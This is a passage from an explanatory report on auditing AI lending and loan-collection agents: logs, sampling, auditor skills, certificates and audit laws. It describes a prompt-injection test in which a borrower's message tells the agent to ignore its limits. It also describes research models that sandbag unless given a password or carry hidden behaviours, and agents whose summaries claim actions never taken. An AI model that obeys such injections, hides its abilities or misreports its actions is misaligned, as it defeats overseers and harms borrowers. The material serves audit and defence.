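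Certavixx Technologies, a company that responded to the FSB, goes further and proposes that the unit of assurance should be the whole arrangement that decides and acts, instead of the model inside it. It points out that model risk, cyber, data and third-party teams may each see one component while nobody is responsible for the authority delegated to the whole arrangement. The lender can reduce that problem by making one manager responsible for the agent's completed tasks, though specialists still have to test the components.

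### Permissions and action logs

An agent can misuse only the access it has. Under the principle of "least privilege", an agent should have no more access than its job requires. This is one of ten principles for managing agents that Singapore's AI Safety Institute lists in a companion to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Others include traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility.

To test permissions, the lender's auditor gets the list of the agent's permissions from the loan system, since the design document may be out of date. The auditor compares this list with the actions that the job requires and questions any extra permissions, such as the ability to open new loans when the agent only rearranges payments.

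The auditor then tries to make the agent break its limits in a test copy of the loan system. In one case the auditor requests a reduction of $501, and in another, three reductions of $400. In a third, a borrower's message tells the agent to ignore its limits and change someone else's account. The auditor also sends the forbidden requests straight to the loan system, using the agent's credentials. If the system accepts them, the limit exists only in the agent's prompt. A model may follow an instruction in its prompt in every test and still break it later, so the loan system itself should enforce the limit.

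In its June 2026 proposals, the FSB suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt personnel controls to them, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The comparison is useful to auditors because firms already have a routine for staff who change jobs or leave. The same checks would show whether a retired agent's credentials still work, or whether a reassigned agent kept its old access.

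An action log should come from the software that carries the agent's requests to other systems. The agent's own summary is weaker evidence, because text generated by a language model can include actions the agent never took. The auditor matches the log against the loan ledger in both directions, as with the refusal letters. If a loan account changed without a log entry, the agent may have acted through a route nobody recorded. A borrower may have received a promise that the lender didn't keep when the log shows a change that isn't in the ledger. This matching works only if the agent has its own login, because nobody can tell its changes from those of the collections staff if they share one.

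### Rare actions with serious consequences

Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions in a year, and 40 of them write off an entire loan. A random sample of 300 actions has only about an 11% chance of including even one write-off, so the auditor should read all 40.

An auditor who reads all 40 of last year's write-offs has no sampling error for that year, but only limited evidence about next year. Even if all 40 were right, an agent that gets 7% of write-offs wrong could have produced that record by luck. To learn more, the auditor can run several hundred realistic test cases through the agent. The lender can also require a person to approve each write-off, as the FSB suggested for transactions above a set amount.

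The log of blocked attempts is also worth reading in full. If the loan system blocked six attempts by the agent to write off a loan, nobody lost money, but the agent tried to do something it shouldn't have. According to Legal 500, Rusu (2026), then the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called the reporting of such near misses a regulatory priority in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

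The auditor still needs the random sample of tasks, because a list of serious actions includes only those someone thought of. An agent that sends 5,000 borrowers the wrong payment date could do more damage than one mistaken write-off, but the list may omit sending letters because it looks harmless.

### Continuous and conditional assurance

Agents can take thousands of actions between two audits. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, has observed that agents work faster than the people who check them. Deloitte argues in *the role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* that assurance must become continuous, because testing agents at one point in time gives only limited confidence in them. Deloitte has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells assurance, but the December example supports it even for a system that takes no actions.

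The FCA has taken a similar position. The Paypers reports that the regulator said agentic systems require continuous, conditional assurance when it announced its examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. "Conditional" can reasonably be read to mean that approval lasts only while stated conditions hold. At the lender, the conditions might be that the model, tools and permissions are the ones the second line tested, that every account change matches a log entry, and that W in the sequential test is below its threshold. If any condition fails, the agent can no longer change accounts and can only draft plans for staff to approve.

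The FCA's published examples don't require this scheme. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that they create no new requirements. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that, in later guidance, the FCA expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

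The lender's software could check its conditions every minute and catch a missing log entry, but it might pass a payment plan that follows every rule and still leaves a borrower without enough money for rent. People who read complete tasks are more likely to notice that, and they can then add a condition for the software to check.

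## Skills, tools and authority of the reviewers

The lender's auditor has matched letters to logs, calculated sample sizes, judged credit files, run paired tests and sent forbidden requests to a loan system. Hardly anyone is good at all of these tasks, so the head of internal audit needs a team. It is better to build the team around the tasks than around job titles, because "AI auditor" can mean almost anything.

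### What each task requires

| Task | Skill | Tool or access | Proof of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Querying databases; matching records from different systems | Read-only access to the decision log, loan accounts and mailing records | Rebuilds a month of refusals from raw data and finds those missing from the log |
| Sampling | Choosing strata and sample sizes; weighting results | A full list of decisions; statistical software | Estimates the error rate in a practice set with a known answer |
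| Judging cases | Underwriting experience; applying a rubric | Applicants' original documents, with the AI output hidden | Finds most known errors in a set of old files and passes most sound decisions |
| Testing the model | Designing paired tests and back-tests; telling real effects from chance | A test copy of the whole system that matches the live version | Finds planted faults and clears copies that have none |
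| Testing security | Attacking permissions, prompts and logins safely | A test copy of the loan system and the agent's credentials | Gets past a known weak limit and explains how to close the gap |
| Subject knowledge | Lending law, the lender's products and its daily routines | Policies, complaints and time with underwriters | Picks the unlawful letters out of a mixed set and explains each choice |

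The last column contains work samples because certificates are weaker proof of skill. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* lists a course on writing prompts and a certificate in "AI-enabled coordinated assurance", among other resources. Someone who has completed both has studied the subject but may still not be able to find 75 refusals missing from a log.

Every auditor on the team should be able to trace one decision from the application form to the letter sent to the applicant, write a criterion that a decision could fail, and explain why 25 clean files are weak evidence. They also need to recognise questions that are beyond them. An auditor who has never heard of run-to-run variation may blame the applicant's name for a decision that changed by chance, and won't think to ask a statistician.

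Model testing and security call for specialists. A lender with one AI system may not have enough work for a full-time specialist in either, so it could hire outsiders to run a security test, design a paired test, or serve on a panel of underwriters that judges difficult files. But outsiders have to learn how the lender works. In a summary of a roundtable on model risk, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reports that many teams and vendors come from outside banking and don't know a bank's processes. Consultancies make money from gaps like this, but the claim is plausible. For example, an outside tester might not know that applications pass through a data feed before they reach the lender's model.

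The lender's own staff should choose what to test and make the final judgement. At least one of them needs to be able to rerun an outsider's code and question the result, because otherwise the head of internal audit will sign a conclusion that nobody in the department understands.

Some auditors doubt that they need much technical skill. ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), from the accountancy body for England and Wales, argues that most AI risk lies in governance, accountability and human oversight, and that internal audit should not try to become a technical function. It also points out that the Global Internal Audit Standards do not require auditors to validate models. The December fault partly supports this view, since there was nothing wrong with the language model. But someone had to compare stored inputs with application forms to find the fault, and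 interviews about roles and responsibilities would not have replaced that work. Starting with governance is reasonable if the auditor then examines the data.

### Evidence on current skills

Second-line functions still approach AI with caution, which may delay its use, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). The summary suggests a shortage of AI expertise and the wish to prove compliance to supervisors as possible causes. It covers three roundtables that the Bank held with regulated firms in late 2025, one each for British-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Participants disagreed about whether second-line staff were too cautious. The Bank had invited the firms to discuss what was holding back their use of AI, and the summary gives no numbers, so it offers a reason to suspect a skills shortage but doesn't show how widespread any shortage is.

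Several participants also said that validation would have to change as generative and agentic systems spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which participants considered untenable or not fully effective for increasingly complex models. They suggested more emphasis on testing and monitoring the outcomes of whole systems and setting limits on them. The second line would then need different people, because someone trained to check how a scoring formula was derived may never have designed a paired test or read an agent's task from beginning to end.

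Surveys of internal auditors give firmer figures, mostly about money. The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit between October and December 2025 for its *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026). The share who called their funding mostly or completely sufficient for their responsibilities fell from 53% to 45% in a year, and the share who called it insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. At financial firms, 40% reported a bigger budget than the year before and 9% a smaller one, compared with 23% and 19% of all respondents. Department heads rarely think they have too much money, so their answers may overstate the shortfall, and a larger budget doesn't prove that anyone on the team can test a model.

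Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than 30% of 213 audit leaders in North America and Europe felt confident about auditing AI-related risks. This figure is limited evidence of skill because Optro, which commissioned the survey, sells audit software, and because confidence is a poor measure of competence. Some leaders may overrate their teams, and others may have doubts because they better understand the difficulty.

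### Can skilled teams find planted faults?

A better way to measure auditors' skill is to give them a model with a known fault and see whether they find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise blind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues followed their example but added harmless models, so that a team couldn't win by distrusting every model. A model is "sandbagging" when it hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could.

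A team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but any of the five could have harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of similar size had to work out which models were underperforming. In its first 160 person-hours, it could question the models, read transcripts of their tests and examine their internal calculations. It missed one of the two underperformers and flagged all three sound models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the underperformer it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

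The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, so inexperience is probably not the explanation. But the other team had built the models to fool them, and accidental faults at a lender may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The false alarms may be the more useful warning for the lender, because if its auditors raised the alarm about three sound versions of the credit system, the credit department would soon stop listening to them.

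Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule because a human auditor who named ten possible faults in every system would not be much help.

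With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining or altering a model's internal calculations did less well overall, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, failed to separate useful signals from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

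Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires access to a model's internals. These results don't refute that, but they suggest that such access is of limited use to an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals. The lender should therefore test its auditors together with the tools they will use.

### A small exercise for the lender's own team

The lender can run its own version in about 160 person-hours, plus the time to prepare it. Someone outside the audit team makes ten test copies of the credit system. Six have one fault each and four have none, but the team doesn't know how many are faulty. The faults should resemble ones that could really happen:

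- the data feed drops a field;
- the search tool retrieves a withdrawn policy;
- the cut-off rule refuses applicants who score exactly 60;
- a line in the prompt marks applicants down for career breaks.

Two copies could have the same type of fault in different places. Some clean copies should have a harmless oddity, such as unusually long assessments. Before the exercise, the person who made the copies checks that each fault changes some decisions. A practice round would show whether file names or dates reveal the answers.

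The team spends up to 16 hours on each copy, with the same access it would have in a real audit. It then records how likely it thinks a fault is, what the fault might be and the supporting evidence. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, a team could win outright only if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every underperformer and at 50% or less for every sound model, and a referee found its evidence clear enough. The lender could use the same thresholds, but it should also require the team to name the correct cause, because the credit department can't repair a model if it knows only that something is wrong with it.

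If the team finds five of the six faults and clears all four clean copies, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%. The lender also learns little from the clean copies, because a team that wrongly flags half of all clean copies would still clear four in a row about 6% of the time. Repeating the exercise with new faults would make the estimates more precise.

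Even one exercise can show why reviewers missed a fault. If nobody compared the application form with the stored input, adding that comparison to the audit plan would help. If an auditor noticed the difference but dismissed it as a formatting problem, the team needs to discuss its evidence more carefully rather than lengthen the plan.

Teams that test language models could also practise on the models from *AuditBench*, which Sheshadri and colleagues have released with their software. Some are built on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. But secret loyalty to a country is an unlikely fault in a credit system, so the lender would learn more from its own copies.

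### When auditors use AI themselves

Auditors increasingly use AI in their own work. The IIA and the software company AuditBoard surveyed 373 senior audit leaders in North America in late 2025, and 83% expected to use AI more over the next year. 35% said they used it extensively in planning and 35% in reporting, but only 19% did so in fieldwork, when auditors gather evidence. Their caution about fieldwork makes sense because a wrong figure from that stage may become the basis of a finding, while an editor can fix a clumsy sentence in a draft report.

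Suppose the lender's auditor uses a language model to list the employers on 3,000 application forms, so that a program can compare them with the stored inputs. The auditor first counts the forms that went in and the results that came out, because the model may have skipped some blurred scans. A colleague lists the employers on a random sample of the forms without seeing the model's answers, then compares the two lists. If the model made no errors on a sample of 299 forms, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of all the forms.

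This sample must include forms where the program found no mismatch, because the model may have missed a second job that the data feed also missed. A person should also read the original form for every individual case included in the report.

The auditor can check a program written by AI by running it on 20 invented records with known answers, including an applicant with two jobs, a duplicate application number and a missing date. If an AI tool summarises the credit policy, someone should read the passages it relied on and look for exceptions it left out. The auditor should keep the prompt, the tool's version and its raw output, as the lender does for its own decisions, so that a colleague can retrace the work.

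If the auditor's tool and the lender's credit system use the same underlying model, both may misread the same document. Even a model from another company may make the same mistake, so a person still has to check the sample. The head of internal audit can plant a few known errors in the tool's output to find out whether auditors trust it too readily.

### Independence in practice

The person who knows a system best may have helped build it. Suppose one of the lender's auditors chose the data feed for the December update while working in the credit department, then moved to audit in January. She could explain the feed to her new colleagues, but someone else should test it.

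Giving advice before launch is less clear-cut. An auditor may tell the credit department that nobody could test a proposed control because the system keeps no record of it. The auditor can still judge the result fairly if the department then decides what to do, but somebody else should audit the replacement control if the auditor designs it.

Heads of internal audit often have a similar conflict. The Internal Audit Foundation found that most were also responsible for something besides audit, most often fraud investigation, followed by ethics and whistleblower programmes, and enterprise risk management. Enterprise risk management is normally second-line work, so when the head of internal audit is responsible for it, someone else has to audit it.

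Auditors can also rely too much on other people's evidence. They can save effort by using some of the credit department's work, but before relying on its error figures or test results, they should recalculate some of the figures from raw data and rerun the tests on cases the department's staff have never seen.

Shared suppliers create a less visible conflict of interest. The company that sold the lender its credit system may also sell the software validators use to test it, or a consultancy may validate a system it recommended. The results could still be right, but the auditor should find out whether the supplier would lose business if the system failed.

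A manager who controls the budget can block a test without forbidding it. If the credit department has to pay for the test copy of its own system, it can keep postponing the expense. The lender's board should instead give internal audit enough money to build the copy and hire specialists. The Internal Audit Foundation reports that most heads of audit answer to the board or its audit committee on audit work, but that those at listed and privately held companies mostly answer to the chief financial officer on administrative matters. A chief financial officer who has already counted the savings from an AI system may not be eager to fund a thorough test of it.

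### Who can delay or stop a release

The lender's validator should have the power to delay an update until the credit department has dealt with her objections. If the chief executive can overrule her, the lender should require a written reason and a deadline for the department to fix the problem, and should inform the board.

Internal audit normally shouldn't have a veto. An auditor who approved every release would share responsibility for the results and could no longer judge them independently. Instead, the auditor can go straight to the board, which can make management stop.

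The auditor can check from the records whether the validator has the power to block a change. Suppose the lender released 30 changes in two years, the validator objected to eight, and none of the 30 was late. The credit department may have fixed all eight problems promptly. To find out, the auditor would compare the date of each fix with the date of the release. If five of the eight changes went live before they were fixed, the validator didn't have the power to block them.

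### The US dispute over relying on internal auditors

US supervisors have recently begun to rely more on banks' own auditors. When examiners find a weakness at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential instruction to fix it. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to rely on the bank's internal audit function to confirm the fix, rather than repeat its work, if they had rated the function satisfactory.

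Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected a month later in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), arguing that internal auditors would in effect displace examiners. He cited the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage-finance companies. The regulator had sometimes accepted the word of the companies' auditors without checking it independently, a practice its inspector general found problematic in 2018. Xiao reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (2026) that by March 2026 risk managers were also warning that the change could compromise independence.

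The Federal Reserve revised its instructions to examiners in April. The *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) requires examiners to assess the internal auditors' validation of a repair and allows them to rely on it if it is satisfactory. Examiners can still do their own checks if the bank has no internal audit function, if they have found that function ineffective, or if it has not validated the repair. This answers part of Barr's objection, because examiners must now judge the particular validation as well as the audit department's general rating.

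Supporters of the wider overhaul want examiners to concentrate on serious risks. Cyprus Mail's *Wall Street banks push Fed to lock in supervisory overhaul before 2028* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley Bank had 19 open MRAs when it collapsed, most of them unrelated to the core causes. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's inspector general, found that examiners took several months to close some findings after banks submitted their evidence. It mainly blamed examiners for waiting until the next annual review, so its report is stronger support for faster decisions than for relying on banks' auditors.

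The new instructions also tell examiners not to wait to see whether a repair lasts. Suppose the Federal Reserve supervised the lender and issued an MRA about data fields that disappear after updates. The credit department restores the missing field in March, internal audit confirms it, and the examiner closes the matter. Nobody will know whether the lender has fixed its update process until the next update. If another field disappears in June, the examiner can issue a new MRA, but more applicants will have received wrong decisions by then.

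The fault might not lead to an MRA. For safety-and-soundness problems, examiners now need to find either a significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances or significant harm that has already happened. Wrong decisions for some of the 170 applicants a month who have two jobs would hardly threaten a lender of this size. Unless the fault also broke a law, the examiner could probably make only a nonbinding "observation". Two former officials told the reporters that banks mostly ignored these in the past. But Barr said that reliance on internal audit would not extend to consumer compliance, so examiners should still check repairs to problems such as inaccurate refusal letters.

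Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators to withdraw their limits on warnings and enforcement. She argued that rapid advances in AI make the probability of cyber harm hard to quantify, according to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*.

Cope (2026), in *Audit committees get breathing room — and more judgment calls*, reports that some banks have reduced sample sizes or tested less often in their own checks since the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation relaxed its audit requirements. Those requirements concern financial reporting, not AI, and many banks have kept their full programmes. But an examiner who relies on internal audit should find out whether the bank has recently reduced its testing.

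Jonas Schuett argues for internal audit at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The disputes in banking suggest an objection, since these auditors would depend on the company for their pay and access, and might have no examiner checking their work. They might also lack the necessary skill. If specialists can misjudge three models out of five after 240 person-hours, an internal auditor's approval could give a board false confidence. However, an auditor wouldn't need to find hidden behaviour to tell the board that the company had released a model before finishing its own required tests.

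## What external audits and certificates cover

Suppose the lender's annual accounts have a clean audit opinion, and the vendor of its credit software has a SOC 2 report on security and a certificate for AI management. All three documents could have been genuine and current on the day the lender wrongly refused the woman with two jobs. None of the reviewers had examined decisions like hers, because nobody had asked them to.

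To work out what an external review covers, a reader has to find out who the reviewer was, what they examined, what criterion they applied and what evidence they gathered. These details are often in the small print, and two reviews that are both called independent audits can differ in all four.

### The audit of the accounts

In a financial-statement audit, an accounting firm checks whether the lender's accounts follow the accounting rules. The firm gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error large enough to influence people who rely on them.

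AI matters to this audit if it affects a figure in the accounts. At the lender, the figure most exposed to AI is the loss allowance, which estimates how much the lender will lose on loans that go bad. Under ISA 540, the international standard on auditing estimates, the auditor can test how managers calculated the allowance, make a separate estimate, or look at what happened to the loans after the year ended. Comparing predicted and actual defaults would test the model's outputs, but the auditor may have enough evidence without doing so.

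A real fault in the model can also be too small to change the audit opinion. In the back-test of the December version, the lowest band of approved applicants had 36 more defaults than expected. If each of those borrowers owed $15,000 and repaid nothing, the extra loss would be $540,000. An auditor who had set materiality at $2 million could still give a clean opinion.

Wrong refusals barely affect the accounts. Even if the lender had wrongly refused $15,000 loans to all 170 people with two jobs who applied in December, its accounts would not list the $2.55 million it never lent. The refusals would concern the auditor only if they led to something like a large fine or a lawsuit.

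### Assurance reports and SOC 2

ISAE 3000 is a standard for assurance on almost any subject other than past financial information. It has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. The criteria used in an engagement must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and they must be available to the report's readers. Apart from these requirements, the parties can choose what to examine.

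One ISAE 3000 report on the lender might conclude that its AI policies contained everything listed in a published framework, which the practitioner could check by reading documents. Another might conclude that no more than 2% of December's automated decisions broke the written lending policy, which would require checking a sample of decisions. A practitioner should decline an engagement that has no rational purpose, but managers still have plenty of room to pick a subject on which they expect to do well.

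A SOC 2 report covers controls at a company that provides services to others, such as the lender's software vendor. A licensed accounting firm writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It covers controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, using evidence such as access logs and records of approved software changes.

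Processing integrity comes closest to covering the quality of decisions, because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the auditor tests the vendor's controls, for example by checking that every application received gets a response, and does not decide whether a score of 57 was right for a particular applicant.

The lender should also read the parts of the report that limit the assurance it gives. One part lists the controls that customers have to operate themselves, which could include checking that the data they send is complete. Another names the suppliers that the auditor excluded, perhaps including the company that runs the language model. The auditor also lists the tests that failed, because some can fail even when the overall opinion is clean.

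Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some leading AI developers hire conventional security auditors, but that methods for checking the security risks specific to AI, such as unusual attacks on a model, are far less developed.

### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. Its requirements include a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

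A certification body sends auditors to examine documents, interview staff and check that the procedures are in use. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. One control in the standard covers testing AI systems, so an auditor might ask the vendor for its test plan and the results for a recent release. The auditor does not have to run the model, and the standard sets no maximum error rate.

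A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It makes an incompetent audit less likely, but a certifier that follows it still assesses only a management system. Under the general rules for such certifiers, a company may not use the certification mark in a way that suggests its product is certified. A certificate also has a stated scope, so if it covers only the vendor's fraud-detection business, it provides no information about the credit software.

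### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market or into service. The assessment covers whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including credit, hiring, education and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own system. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark.

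The eighth area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the relevant EU-recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside certifier approved by a national authority. AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I generally goes through the assessment those laws already require, which may not involve an outside assessor.

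This regime requires providers of high-risk systems to test outputs against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Under self-assessment, however, the company that wants to sell the system designs the tests and judges the results. A notified body can ask for more tests and must carry out its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also examine the training data and, if other means prove insufficient, the trained model.

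The EU limited outside assessment because few certifiers had experience with credit or hiring software, and requiring their use could have delayed every product. Authorities can still demand a provider's documents later and order changes. But a CE mark advertised by the lender's vendor reflects the vendor's own judgement. The mark also covers the system as supplied, so it would not show that the lender's data feed passed on both jobs.

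Like the Act's logging rules, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

| Review | Reviewer | Required tests of model outputs | What a reader may believe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the accounts | Accounting firm | None as such; the auditor may test a model that affects a material figure | The accounts contain no material misstatement |
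| ISAE 3000 report | Accounting firm or other qualified practitioner | Only if the chosen criterion concerns outputs | The stated subject met the stated criteria |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Licensed accounting firm | None | The vendor's controls had a suitable design and worked during the period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | None; the auditor checks the organisation's testing process | The organisation's AI management system meets the standard, within the stated scope |
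| EU self-assessment | The provider | Yes, by the provider | The provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| EU assessment by a notified body | Outside certifier | Yes, by the provider; the certifier may add its own | An outsider accepted the evidence that the system meets the requirements |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than most of these by requiring an outside auditor to calculate statistics about a tool's results. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

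The main figure is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the lender uses such a tool to choose whom to interview for underwriting jobs.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
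| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The women's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.80 threshold of the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment law. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity. The lender could publish the figure and keep using the tool, though it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

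A high ratio offers limited reassurance too. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample but wouldn't help find good underwriters. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool rejected any particular person for a bad reason.

The figure may not describe the lender's own applicants. The rules accompanying the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allow an employer to rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose nine other employers each have as many applicants as the lender, and the tool selects 30% of both men and women at all nine. In the pooled data, the tool selects 1,800 of 6,000 men and 1,170 of 4,000 women, so the women's ratio is 0.98, although the lender's own ratio is 0.75.

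Much else depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists several points the rules leave open, including how the auditor gets access to the tool and whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If the lender's recruiters reject more women after seeing the tool's recommendations, an audit of the tool alone would not show this.

#### Who published an audit, and who checked

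For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that uses no such tool has nothing to publish, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The same discretion may explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.80, since an employer with an embarrassing result could decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study the organization helped carry out, adds that job seekers can't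 be expected to find or use the audits that do exist.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These instances are only potential because the staff were working from what the companies had published and faced the same uncertainty as Wright and colleagues.

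DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants most need a regulator in those cases, because they can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. The department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

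Penalties start at $500 for a first violation (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). A fine of that size gives an employer little reason to pay for an audit if the employer expects the department to miss most violations.

### New rules for frontier AI developers

Legislators have also begun to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Illinois was the first to do so when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as one, whichever is later. At the time of enactment, the frontier AI laws in California and New York did not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

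The auditor will need technical expertise in AI safety and will assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers the law's section on "frontier AI frameworks", documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework within the topics that the law lists, so it partly sets the criterion for its own audit. A developer that makes vague promises may pass more easily than one that commits to specific tests. The auditor will decide whether the developer "substantially complied", in the words of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate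 frontier AI*. A clean report would give readers reason to believe that the company largely followed its rules, but not that its model is safe.

California then took a voluntary approach. According to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, to assess AI models and systems. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive covers both laws). An earlier text of SB 813 had two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and one for substantially exceeding them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If the final standards keep that distinction, a reader will have to check which set a company met.

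#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls over its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

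The company sets its own intentions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing, so six clean reports could use six different criteria. The Accord also creates no legal duty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

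The companies have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired at the end of December could give those committees little more than a plan or a first impression by then.

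Two of the signatories have also promised to embed outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to do this and committed Anthropic to it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could watch a release decision as staff make it, instead of reconstructing it from minutes months later. US bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons, and critics worry that some examiners come to see problems the way the bank does. Embedded evaluators would face the same pressure without a supervisor's legal powers, unless their contracts gave them a right to publish or to report to a regulator.

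### Four levels of confidence

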